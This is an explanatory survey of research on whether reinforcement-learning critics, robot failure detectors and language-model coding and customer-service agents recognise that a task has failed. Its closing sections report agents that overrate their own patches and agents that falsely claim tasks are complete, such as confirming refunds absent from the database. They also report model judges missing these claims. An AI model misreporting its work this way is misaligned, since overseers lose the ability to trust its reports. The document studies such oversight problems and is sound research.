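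Temporal-difference learning can spread this error. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent moving at random in one of two rooms separated by a wall, with a reward available only in the lower room. An agent in the upper room can never reach the reward, so the true value of every position there is zero. After training on 100 recorded trajectories, networks that learned by temporal differences overestimated the value far into the upper room, while networks that learned from actual returns did so only in a narrow strip beside the wall.

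They call this *leakage propagation*. Points on either side of the wall have nearly the same coordinates, so the network gives the strip too high a value. The update then uses the strip's value in the target for states that lead into it, so the error spreads to those states and then to states further away.

A simple model shows how far the error travels. Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting at the wall, and let every true value be zero. The network's blurring holds the estimate for state 0 at some positive error e. From any other state, the agent steps away from the wall with probability p, which is below one half, and towards it with probability q = 1 − p. Temporal-difference learning settles when each estimate satisfies

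v(s) = γ[p·v(s+1) + q·v(s−1)]

The solution is v(s) = e·rˢ, where

r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

The error therefore shrinks by a constant factor r with each step from the wall. With p = 0.4, the error remaining ten steps from the wall is about 5% of e when γ = 0.9, 64% when γ = 0.99 and 95% when γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the estimates throughout the dead end approach that of its most overrated state. The correction in the previous example was only slow, but further training doesn't remove this error because the updates have already converged.

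Several remedies change which states the network treats as similar. Penedones and colleagues first moved the two sides of the walls apart by hand in a different maze, and the learned values became much sharper. They then trained a network to predict how many steps separate two states, and gave its internal representation to the critic as input. This also reduced the error, though by less, and they tested it only in simple two-dimensional rooms. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* feeds the critic Fourier features, waves of different frequencies that help a network learn sharper changes. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) addresses the spread itself by adjusting the updates according to how uncertain the value estimate is in each state.

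Leakage should be weaker when a failure greatly changes the observations. Penedones and colleagues note that a sudden drop in value need not cause leakage if the observations before and after it look very different. A critic should therefore learn the drop in value more easily when a cup shatters than when a box ends up one square too far to the left.

Agents that plan ahead can fail to distinguish between possible futures, as well as between states. A model trained with squared error to predict what happens next learns the average of the possibilities. If a ball might roll off either side of a table, the average prediction is a ball in the middle of the table. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* proves that, under its stated conditions, a planner that is given only the average future can't avoid an irreversible outcome, however much it searches or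 replans.

A critic can also get a sharp boundary wrong without blurring it. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained agents to bid in a series of five auctions against a rival who always bid 5. Around the time one agent's performance collapsed, they examined its critic's estimates for bids with two auctions left. By their reference calculation, a losing bid was worth about 10 and a bid just above 5 about 15. The critic's estimates implied about 0 and −5. Its jump was sharp and in the right place but went in the wrong direction, and its values were too low instead of too high.

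This reversal favours losing bids. An agent that always loses gets zero reward and rarely sees the outcomes that could correct the critic. The evidence comes from one moment in one training run, so it shows that such a reversal can occur but not how often. It also shows that a critic can misjudge a threshold badly without being overconfident.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Some agents estimate a separate value for each available action. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. *Q-learning*, a widely used method, updates these estimates towards the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated action value in the next state. Using the highest estimate introduces an upward bias.

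Suppose an agent in a dead end has ten actions, all with a true value of 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, even though each one is unbiased. Q-learning uses that highest estimate as the value of the state, so it tends to assign a positive value to a dead end.

Repeated updates can amplify the bias. If the dead state leads back to itself and fresh errors of this size enter every update, the average estimate settles where V = γ(V + 1.54), which is about 152 when γ = 0.99. Errors a hundredth as large would still sustain an estimate of about 1.5, more than the value of certain success in a task where the reward for success is 1. Errors in a real network are not independent across updates, so these figures illustrate the feedback but don't predict its size.

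*Double Q-learning* uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the second set's error for the chosen action averages zero, and the bias of 1.54 disappears. Double DQN, the usual deep-learning version, takes its second set from an older copy of the same network, so the errors are related. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN removes only some of the overestimation, and instead trains two action-value functions that each learn from the other.

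A stricter method, clipped double Q-learning, uses the lower of two estimates. For a single action with a true value of 0 and the same random errors, the lower estimate averages −0.56. The method can therefore replace overestimation with underestimation, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a finding that the underestimation can become excessive when uncertainty is high.

Overestimation is harder to correct when an agent learns offline, from a fixed collection of recorded runs. An agent that learns by acting will eventually try an overrated action and get a worse result than it estimated, but an offline agent can't try the action, so its error may last. Pessimistic offline methods lower the estimates for actions that the records rarely or never contain. Some subtract a penalty for uncertainty, while others train the critic to rate unrecorded actions below recorded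 ones. In the engine example, either approach would lower the inflated estimate that supported the other errors.

Because of this pessimism, a low value might mean that the run has failed or only that the situation is unfamiliar, so stopping every run whose value falls below a threshold would also halt safe but unusual runs. Pessimism about actions also doesn't help much when the network mistakes a dead end for a familiar, winnable state in which the action is common.

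### Values based on moves the agent won't make

A critic can also be wrong without any noise. Q-learning uses the highest action value in each next state, as if the agent could choose all of those actions. But a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent a policy that does. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call the resulting error *delusional bias* in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*.

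Their smallest example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, and two actions, with no discounting. The action "go" moves to the next state, and taking it in s₄ ends the run with a reward of 2. The action "quit" ends the run with no reward, except in s₁, where it earns 0.3 and has a one-in-ten chance of jumping to s₄. An unrestricted agent would always choose "go" and earn 2.

The critic has only two adjustable numbers. One of them, θ, determines all the estimates for "go": 0.8θ in s₁ and s₂, and −θ in s₃ and s₄. In s₂ and s₃, the estimate for "quit" is fixed at 0, so the agent chooses "go" in s₂ only if θ is positive and in s₃ only if θ is negative. θ can't be both, so the agent can never walk the whole row. The best policy it can represent quits in s₁ and chooses "go" if it lands in s₄, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. In the researchers' test case, ordinary Q-learning settled on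 a policy that earns only 0.3.

The order of training can also produce a large overestimate. Suppose that the critic learns about one state at a time, starting from the end, and fits each target exactly before moving on:

| State in this round | Target for "go" | θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| s₄ | 2 | −2 |
| s₃ | 2 | −2 |
| s₂ | 2 | 2.5 |
| s₁ | 2 | 2.5 |

The critic's estimate for "go" in s₁ is now 2. But with θ = 2.5, its estimate for "go" in s₃ is −2.5, so the agent will quit there and earn nothing. The high estimate in s₁ came from a choice in s₃ that the agent no longer makes. A different agent could still collect the reward from s₁ or s₂, so neither state is a dead end in itself. But this agent passes its point of no return as soon as it sets off, when its estimate is the maximum possible.

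Neither more data nor a larger network of fixed size can solve this, because any such network will be unable to represent some combination of choices. Lu and colleagues store each value together with the choices it depends on, and discard the value if no setting of the network can produce all those choices. For small problems, this provably finds the best policy that the network can represent. They also ran a small grid world ten times, each time describing its states to the critic with a different set of random numbers. Ordinary methods produced policies worth nothing in nine of the ten runs, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

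Keeping track of so many combinations is impractical for large problems. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) approximates this with less computation by penalising inconsistent targets and searching over several critics at once. It improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a lot. That is indirect evidence that delusional bias matters in deep networks, but it doesn't show how often the bias keeps an estimate high after a failure.

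### Failures that the observations don't show

Even a perfectly trained critic would miss a failure that doesn't show in its inputs. In one task, Wang, Bowden and colleagues simulated a robot arm picking up a square nut and placing it on a peg. The arm's policy had never learned to recover from dropping the nut, so a drop was final. Successful and failed attempts often looked identical until something went wrong.

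In one attempt, the gripper closed on the nut at a bad angle. The critic immediately rated success as very unlikely, a few steps before the nut slipped out, and its rating stayed as low as possible after that irreversible failure. But the nut sometimes slipped from a grip that looked good, and then the critic could at best detect the slip once it happened. In another attempt, a bad-looking grip caused a false alarm, but the nut shifted into place against the peg and the arm succeeded.

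How developers label hidden failures affects how quickly the estimate can fall. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a robot's value model on videos divided into stages. When an attempt fails, the frames before the failing stage get the same rising values as in a successful attempt, because they contain no visible sign of the outcome. Labelling those frames zero would teach the model to give low values to successful attempts too.

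After the failing stage begins, the label for the smooth output falls gradually, at the same rate as it rises in a successful attempt. A typical successful attempt lasts 73 seconds, and its label rises from about 0.23 to 1. At that rate, the label takes about 34 seconds to halve after a failure, so an overseer who waited for the value to halve would detect the failure late even if the model matched these labels perfectly. ValueFormer also has a second output with on-or-off labels, which can change abruptly.

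Better sensors or a memory of earlier observations can reveal some hidden failures. If a robot's microphone picks up the sound of a part snapping, a critic that retains the sound could keep its estimate low after the noise has stopped, unlike a critic that receives only the latest camera image.

### What remains when training stops

Slow correction is the only one of these mechanisms that needs ongoing updates. If an agent keeps learning after deployment and makes ten decisions a second, 693 visits take a little over a minute. A frozen critic keeps whatever error remained after training. Suppose a dead state started with an estimate of 0.8 and the agent visited it 100 times in training, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The estimate would freeze at about 0.72. If the observations in that state never change and the critic has no memory, it will output 0.72 at every step until someone ends the run.

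The errors from missing data, leakage and delusional bias also stay in the frozen weights. Missing data may matter more after deployment, because runs continue into states where a training run would have ended. A frozen agent that picks the action with the highest estimate keeps favouring actions whose value the critic overestimates. Hidden failures remain a problem whether or not the network is still learning.

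*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a frozen critic in an environment with a finite number of rewards, such as one for collecting a diamond. The critic's value estimate began high and fell to almost zero as the agent collected the rewards. The paper proposes that the critic used the agent's inventory to judge how much reward remained, since new items lowered the estimate. A low estimate in this environment meant that the agent had already earned most of its rewards. If the critic does rely on the inventory, a fatal mistake that left the inventory unchanged might hardly lower the estimate.

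## Do robots' predictions of success fall when the task has failed?

Some robots evaluate a planned movement before making it, using a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a given series of actions. Some world models also output a value for the predicted result, which the robot can use to choose between plans. This only helps if plans that will fail get lower values than plans that will succeed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *World Models Dream of Success* that one released model gave both kinds of plan almost the same value.

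### Turning successful runs into failures

The model was Cosmos Policy, which outputs a robot's actions, predicted camera images and a value. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles household objects.

Xu and colleagues started from recorded demonstrations in which the arm succeeded. They kept the actions up to a chosen moment and altered the later ones in one of six ways, each at several strengths: the arm overshot the object, let it slip on the way, shook on contact, gripped too weakly, let go too early or tilted its wrist. They then ran every altered sequence in the simulator from the original starting position and labelled it by the result. They needed to run the sequences because most of the alterations did not cause failure. In the Goal group of tasks, 484 altered sequences failed and 1,196 still succeeded.

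The model evaluated each sequence before anything had gone wrong. It received the camera image from just before the first altered action and a block of 16 actions. It predicted the resulting scene and gave it a value, then did the same for the original actions from the same image. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can foresee failure. It can't measure detection lag, because the researchers didn't read the value after the failure. Some failures may also become visible only after the 16 actions end.

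### High values for failures, low values for everything

On the Goal tasks, the released model gave 79% of the failing sequences a value above 0.5. The average value was 0.601 for failing sequences and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, and the AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on its original data plus 242 verified failures and 580 altered sequences that had still succeeded. The added sequences all came from Goal tasks, but from different demonstrations than the test sequences. The table compares the released and retrained models on all four groups of tasks.

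| Tasks | Model | Failures valued above 0.5 | Successes valued at 0.5 or below | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | released | 79.1% | 30.5% | 0.497 |
| Goal | retrained | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| Spatial | released | 65.7% | 36.6% | 0.518 |
| Spatial | retrained | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| Object | released | 54.5% | 57.4% | 0.464 |
| Object | retrained | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | released | 2.5% | 99.7% | 0.479 |
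| LIBERO-10 | retrained | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

On LIBERO-10, both models gave low values to nearly all of the failures, but also to more than 99% of the successes, and the AUROC is again close to chance. An overseer who looked only at the failures would wrongly think that the models could detect them. Discounting may explain the low values, because LIBERO-10 tasks are long. With γ = 0.99, even a certain success has a value below 0.5 when it is 69 or more steps away.

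Retraining clearly helped on the Goal tasks, though only the best of four training runs brought the share of failures given a value above 0.5 down to 30%. In the other three runs, the share was between 38% and 43%. A control model that received the same amount of further training on only the original data didn't improve.

The gains also depended on the type of failure. Compared with the control, retraining raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips and from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases, but left it at about 0.5 for shaking on contact. For wrist tilts, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successes with low values also rose, from 35% to 68%. The control already detected overshoots well, with an AUROC of 0.88.

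The released model may have given failures high values partly because it had been trained on demonstrations that began the same way and ended in success. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations missing from the original training data, and the model valued just 26% of those above 0.5. But these 53 failures came from only three demonstrations, too few to tell whether the values were lower because the demonstrations were unfamiliar or because the tasks were different.

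### Why the model could ignore the actions

Critics often lack data about failures, but the original training data here included 300 failed runs among its 2,000 records. Xu and colleagues suggest another cause. If each situation in the data appears with only one action, a model can fit every outcome from the situation alone, without learning how the action affects it.

If the training data also includes a pair of examples in which the same situation leads to success after one action and failure after another, a model that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success, p. Its cross-entropy penalty on the pair is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can bring the penalty close to zero, so training now favors using it. This shows that the original data allowed the model to ignore actions, but not that it did. In a separate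 check on recordings from another robot, the researchers reversed whole action sequences, and the value estimate changed by less than 0.01.

They also compared two sources of failures. One model trained on 140 failures from the robot's own runs, and another trained on 140 altered demonstrations. Both had the same number of failures per task, the same successful examples and the same amount of training. The average gap between the values of successful and failing sequences was 0.014 for the first model and 0.124 for the second. Training on the robot's own failures mostly lowered the values of successes and failures together. The two sets differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared beginnings may not be the only reason for the difference.

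Correct labels also mattered. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the average value of successful actions in the training set fell to 0.147. The model's estimates were lower and separated success from failure less well than those of the model trained with verified labels.

A test in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, comes closer to measuring whether a prediction falls after a failure. Xu and colleagues recorded 225 attempts to operate drawers and doors and read the predicted value three-quarters of the way through each. Even that late, the released model's values separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of only 0.634. After 5,000 steps of training that included drawer and door failures, the AUROC rose to 0.839. But the same network also controls the robot, which then opened a drawer in 25 of 30 attempts, down from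 28, and closed a double door in 26 of 30, down from 30.

One experiment used Ctrl-World, a world model that predicts video, with a physical arm that moved a cup. It tested whether the model's prediction for a failing sequence was closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. When the model had trained only on successes, its prediction was closer to the success in 27 of 30 cases. After it had also trained on verified failures, this fell to 10 of 30. Three people who watched 15 of the predicted videos judged 8 to be successes before the retraining and none after it. The automatic measure needs recordings of both outcomes, so it can't detect failures during a run.

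### Reading the policy's internal activity

Many robots use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so most have no critic. Their internal activity may still differ between runs going well and runs going badly.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small detector that reads a VLA's last-layer activity and outputs a failure score. It learns from past runs labeled only as successes or failures. One version adds up the scores from each step, so its total can never fall, unlike KataGo's estimate, which fluctuates.

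The test included tasks that the detector had never seen. In LIBERO-10, failed runs always last until the time limit while successful ones stop early, so a detector could get a perfect score by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the length of its shortest run. Averaged over four simulated set-ups, the detector's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.78. The probabilities that the VLAs assigned to their own actions reached only 0.54 to 0.62, depending on how they were summarized. On a physical arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks.

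The detector often responded when the robot carried on after failing. In two simulated examples, the robot missed its grasp but still moved as if to place the object, and the detector's score rose enough to trigger an alarm. On the physical arm, alarms came after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper. The researchers also marked failure times by hand and found that some thresholds could trigger an alarm before the failure. They set the thresholds using successful runs of familiar tasks, to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded that limit in three of the five set-ups.

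### Comparing successive plans

A VLA usually plans several actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. If it plans ten actions and carries out five, the last five of the old plan cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. A large difference between them suggests that the robot keeps switching between courses of action.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined this signal with a measure of how unusual the VLA's internal activity is. If f is the current activity, μ its average over the training data and Σ its covariance there, the measure is

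(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

One signal grows as the activity moves away from the average, and fastest in directions that varied little during training. An alarm sounds if either signal passes its threshold. Neither signal requires examples of failure.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on two VLAs and six physical tasks, with about 80 runs for each combination. They graded it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. They aren't comparable with AUROCs, because random guessing would score about the share of runs that fail, whereas its AUROC would be about 0.5.

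Their timing score is roughly the fraction of a run that has passed when the alarm sounds, with a missed failure counted as 1. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. Because the score counts time from the start of the run, it can't show how long after a failure the alarm sounded. The researchers didn't mark a moment of failure because they consider it arbitrary when a robot may retry.

This detector can miss a robot that fails in a consistent way, for example by stopping confidently or ignoring its instruction, because its successive plans agree and its internal activity can look normal. But an overseer would need an independent signal to catch a robot that confidently stops too early.

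### Using the actions alone

A third detector, from *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), needs no access to the robot's network. It uses a small network trained on past runs to estimate the probability of failure from the disagreement between successive plans, the overall size of the planned movements, the time elapsed and the task description.

ActProbe reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 on unseen tasks using only the first quarter of each simulated run, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for one version of the *SAFE* detector. Many failures have probably not happened by then, so this is closer to predicting failure than to recognizing it. Since ActProbe is given the task description, part of its score may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

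Huang and colleagues then moved the detector, without further training, from a simulated arm to a physical humanoid robot. In 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, it was right 11 times, meaning that it raised an alarm when the attempt failed or raised no alarm when it succeeded. The *SAFE* detector was right 5 times. On each attempt, either a rule that always raises an alarm or a rule that never does would be right, so the better of the two would have been right at least 12 times, more often than either detector.

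### From simulation to a physical robot

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke the network's internal activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and gave many of them names such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". In one failed simulated attempt, the features for closing the gripper came on several times, but the feature for a grasped bowl never did. The robot carried on even though the network's activity differed from that of a successful grasp. The alarm went off at step 66, 32 steps after the failure began.

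With the VLA π0.5 in simulation, a monitor based on the named features had an AUROC of 0.991. It detected 99% of failures, typically ten steps after they began, and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor based on the raw activity had an AUROC of 0.988 but typically took 25 steps to detect a failure.

On a physical arm, the same kind of monitor scored only 0.70 on a task with a pot, a lid and a stove, and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task. The raw activity scored 0.74 and 0.61. The uncertainty ranges for all four results include chance. The best of several other versions that the researchers had specified in advance scored 0.84 and 0.70.

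Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its frames came after the failure began, compared with 64–66% in simulation for OpenVLA, another VLA. The small number of physical attempts doesn't seem to be the cause, because the typical AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00 when the researchers cut the simulated data to the same number of runs. But they kept those simulated failures at full length. Cutting them off two seconds after the failure began would test the explanation more directly, since camera noise and other physical differences could also contribute to the drop.

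The physical results were better on the stove task, where the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. Its alarms typically came two seconds before the operator stepped in, which was about when the attempt went wrong.

Some alarms in simulation came before the failure began. A failure was taken to begin when the robot last dropped the object or, if earlier, at the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached. In two groups of OpenVLA tasks, 29–38% of the alarms from raw activity came before that point, compared with 7–21% for the best version with named features. An early alarm could be a useful warning or a response to something irrelevant in a run that happened to fail later, and both raise the AUROC.

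### Training confidence on outcomes

OpenVLA assigns a probability to each movement it chooses. A high probability means the model ranks that movement well above the alternatives, not that the task is likely to succeed. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tried to make these probabilities reflect the chance of success by training the policy itself on past successes and failures.

The training used pairs of moments, one from a successful run and one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. It penalised the model unless its average action probability was at least 0.2 higher in the successful run. On LIBERO-10, this raised the AUROC of the policy's action probabilities from 0.45 to 0.73 when they were summarised the same way before and after training. A different summary gave 0.74.

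The training also changed what the robot did. The original policy succeeded in 58 of 100 test runs, while three retrained versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53. A linear detector that read the original policy's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The retrained policy's advantage over this detector was about 0.10 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.20), so Godwin couldn't establish that retraining the policy was better than adding a detector.

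In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of success from how familiar the policy's internal activity was, without changing the policy. They gave every frame of the successful demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and trained a small network to predict the lists. If a situation appears n times, the best prediction is the average of its n lists, whose squared entries average 1/n. Large outputs therefore indicate unfamiliar situations. The researchers then used past successes and failures to turn these outputs into probabilities.

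In simulation, VLAConf detected failures with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.731 for a linear model trained on labelled outcomes. A forecast that always gave the average success rate, like the constant 95% estimate, had the lowest calibration error, at 0.017 compared with 0.062 for VLAConf. But its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, and its Brier score was 0.094, worse than VLAConf's 0.068.

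The low estimates also had some practical use. When a stronger policy briefly took over in the 10% of simulated runs with the lowest confidence, the success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. With random handovers in 9% of runs, it was 89.7%. The researchers picked the low-confidence runs after seeing each run in full, so the result doesn't show that a live threshold would have picked the same ones.

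Results on a physical arm were weaker. The last column of the table gives the Brier score for always forecasting each task's final success rate.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the final success rate, which nobody knows in advance. But it scored better than VLAConf on all three tasks without distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, so these Brier scores are no evidence that VLAConf could distinguish them on the physical arm.

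## Do language-model agents know, once they have finished, that they failed?

An overseer can ask a language-model agent how likely it is that its work succeeded, but the answer is useful only if it tends to be lower for failed work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with coding agents, whose work is easy to grade because automated tests can check whether the code does what the task required.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

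Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across four files.

A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it saw the task description and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the run, it saw the steps taken so far. After the work, it saw the finished *patch*, the set of changes to the code. It could read files but not run tests. The final estimate therefore came from a fresh copy of the model reviewing the patch, not from the agent that wrote it.

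The table gives the average estimates. The last row comes from a review in which the model was prompted to find bugs. Some entries are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by a point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks actually solved** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
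| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

In the ordinary review, the estimates averaged 2 to 3.5 times the true success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

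The unadjusted estimates made before and after the work had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77, where lower is better. Every one of these methods therefore did worse than always estimating 50%, which scores 0.25.

### Why a finished patch can make the estimate worse

An estimate made before the work can't depend on how the attempt went. It can only reflect how hard the task looks. A reviewer with the finished patch has the task description too, so its estimates should separate successes from failures at least as well. For all three models, they did slightly worse:

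| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

These figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Claude's 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the differences between the first two rows is statistically significant on its own, though all three are in the same direction. The firmer conclusion is that seeing the result brought no clear improvement.

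Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%. The explanation given was that the agent might fail because it would have to know the exact name of a Chromium setting without being able to look it up. After the work, the reviewer described what the patch added, called its logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

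Coherent code is weak evidence on a risk like that one, since a tidy patch can still use the wrong name. But the reviewer's explanation was about the visible merits of the patch it was assessing. More generally, the researchers found that ordinary reviewers listed a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were well above the true success rates.

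### Falling confidence during the work

While the agents were working, Claude's estimates fell between the first and last checkpoints in 97% of runs, and GPT's fell in 71%. But the average estimates for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout, so an overseer could be wrong to read a fall as the agent noticing trouble.

Claude's estimates fell more in runs that succeeded (46 points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points), so an overseer who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped successes a little more often than chance. Gemini's estimates became somewhat more informative, as their AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

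The experiment doesn't establish what caused the general fall. One possibility is that the prompt asked about signs of confusion, which also appear in successful runs as fruitless searches, failed commands and edits that the agent later reverses. Another is that the work is incomplete at every checkpoint, however well it is going.

The low estimates did not last either. Three-quarters of the way through the runs, Claude's average estimate of success was 17%, below its true success rate. The average was 61% when a reviewer saw only the finished patches from the same runs, not the difficulties in producing them.

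### What asking for bugs changed

The bug-finding version of the review prompt told the agent to search for flaws, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. One patch that failed was supposed to make an identifier available in the online catalogue OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and estimated an 85% chance of success. The agent searching for bugs followed the data further, found that the function producing the output still left the field out, and estimated 25%.

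Across all the tasks, the search for bugs reduced overconfidence. If an overseer accepted every patch with an estimate of 70% or more, 72% of the failed patches would get through after an ordinary review, compared with 45% after a search for bugs. The search cost $0.52 per task, and the ordinary review cost $0.23.

A lower estimate isn't necessarily a more informative one, though. If a prompt takes 12 points off every estimate, an overconfident model becomes better calibrated but no better at telling good patches from bad. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell on each kind of patch:

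| Average fall in the estimate | Patches that worked | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates for failed and successful patches alike. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones, which is what an overseer needs. But the error bars are wide, and a gap this large could arise by chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

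GPT's result also shows how easily calibration can be improved. The researchers grouped estimates by level and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. The search for bugs reduced GPT's gap from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates, reduced it to 0.01 without any new review. When the original estimates barely separate success from failure, a correction like this moves them all close to the average success rate. Giving every attempt exactly that rate would be perfectly calibrated but would identify no failures.

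An overseer can't rely on agreement between models either, because their unanimous predictions were usually wrong. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks (counting an estimate above 50% as a prediction of success), but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In the search for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

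### Reports of success and the state of the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents report unprompted at the end of a task. A *false success* is a report that a task is done when the state of the environment shows it isn't, such as a message confirming a refund that isn't in the database.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark grades a conversation by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Of the 9,876 conversations Advani collected from eight model families, 1,730 failed. He sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been cancelled" or "I cannot". People who read 200 of these conversations agreed with the automatic label in 91.5% of cases.

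In the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the records, 45–48% of failures were false successes. With all three kinds of task combined, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state independently, and only 3% of failures were false successes. Such checks may stop an agent from ending a conversation with a false claim, though Advani treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only setting with these checks, it had just 15 false successes, and it also differed from the other settings in other ways. For example, one of the search phrases was for refund amounts, which suits retail conversations better than phone troubleshooting.

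These are percentages of the failed conversations. Most conversations succeeded, so false successes made up about 6% of all conversations. That makes them easy to overlook, because an overseer who believes every report of success will usually be right.

In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, coding agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so no one has to interpret the wording of their reports. Separate tests check what the agents changed. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a report, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88%, and was 70% on the hardest.

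The AppWorld figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always wrote "success" when they finished, so their reports carried no information. The figure also leaves out runs that stopped without a report. The AppWorld models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are much older than those in the customer-service data, so the two rates can't show whether coding agents are worse than conversational ones.

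### Why model judges made the same mistake

Developers often use another language model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of the customer-service conversations. He varied the test by giving them the full transcript, removing the agent's closing message or all its words, supplying a checklist, or telling them to go through the conversation turn by turn. He also gave three of them the full specification of the correct result, which the agent never had.

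Across all combinations, the highest AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Its AUROC was 0.58 with the message, and at most 0.63 with the full specification.

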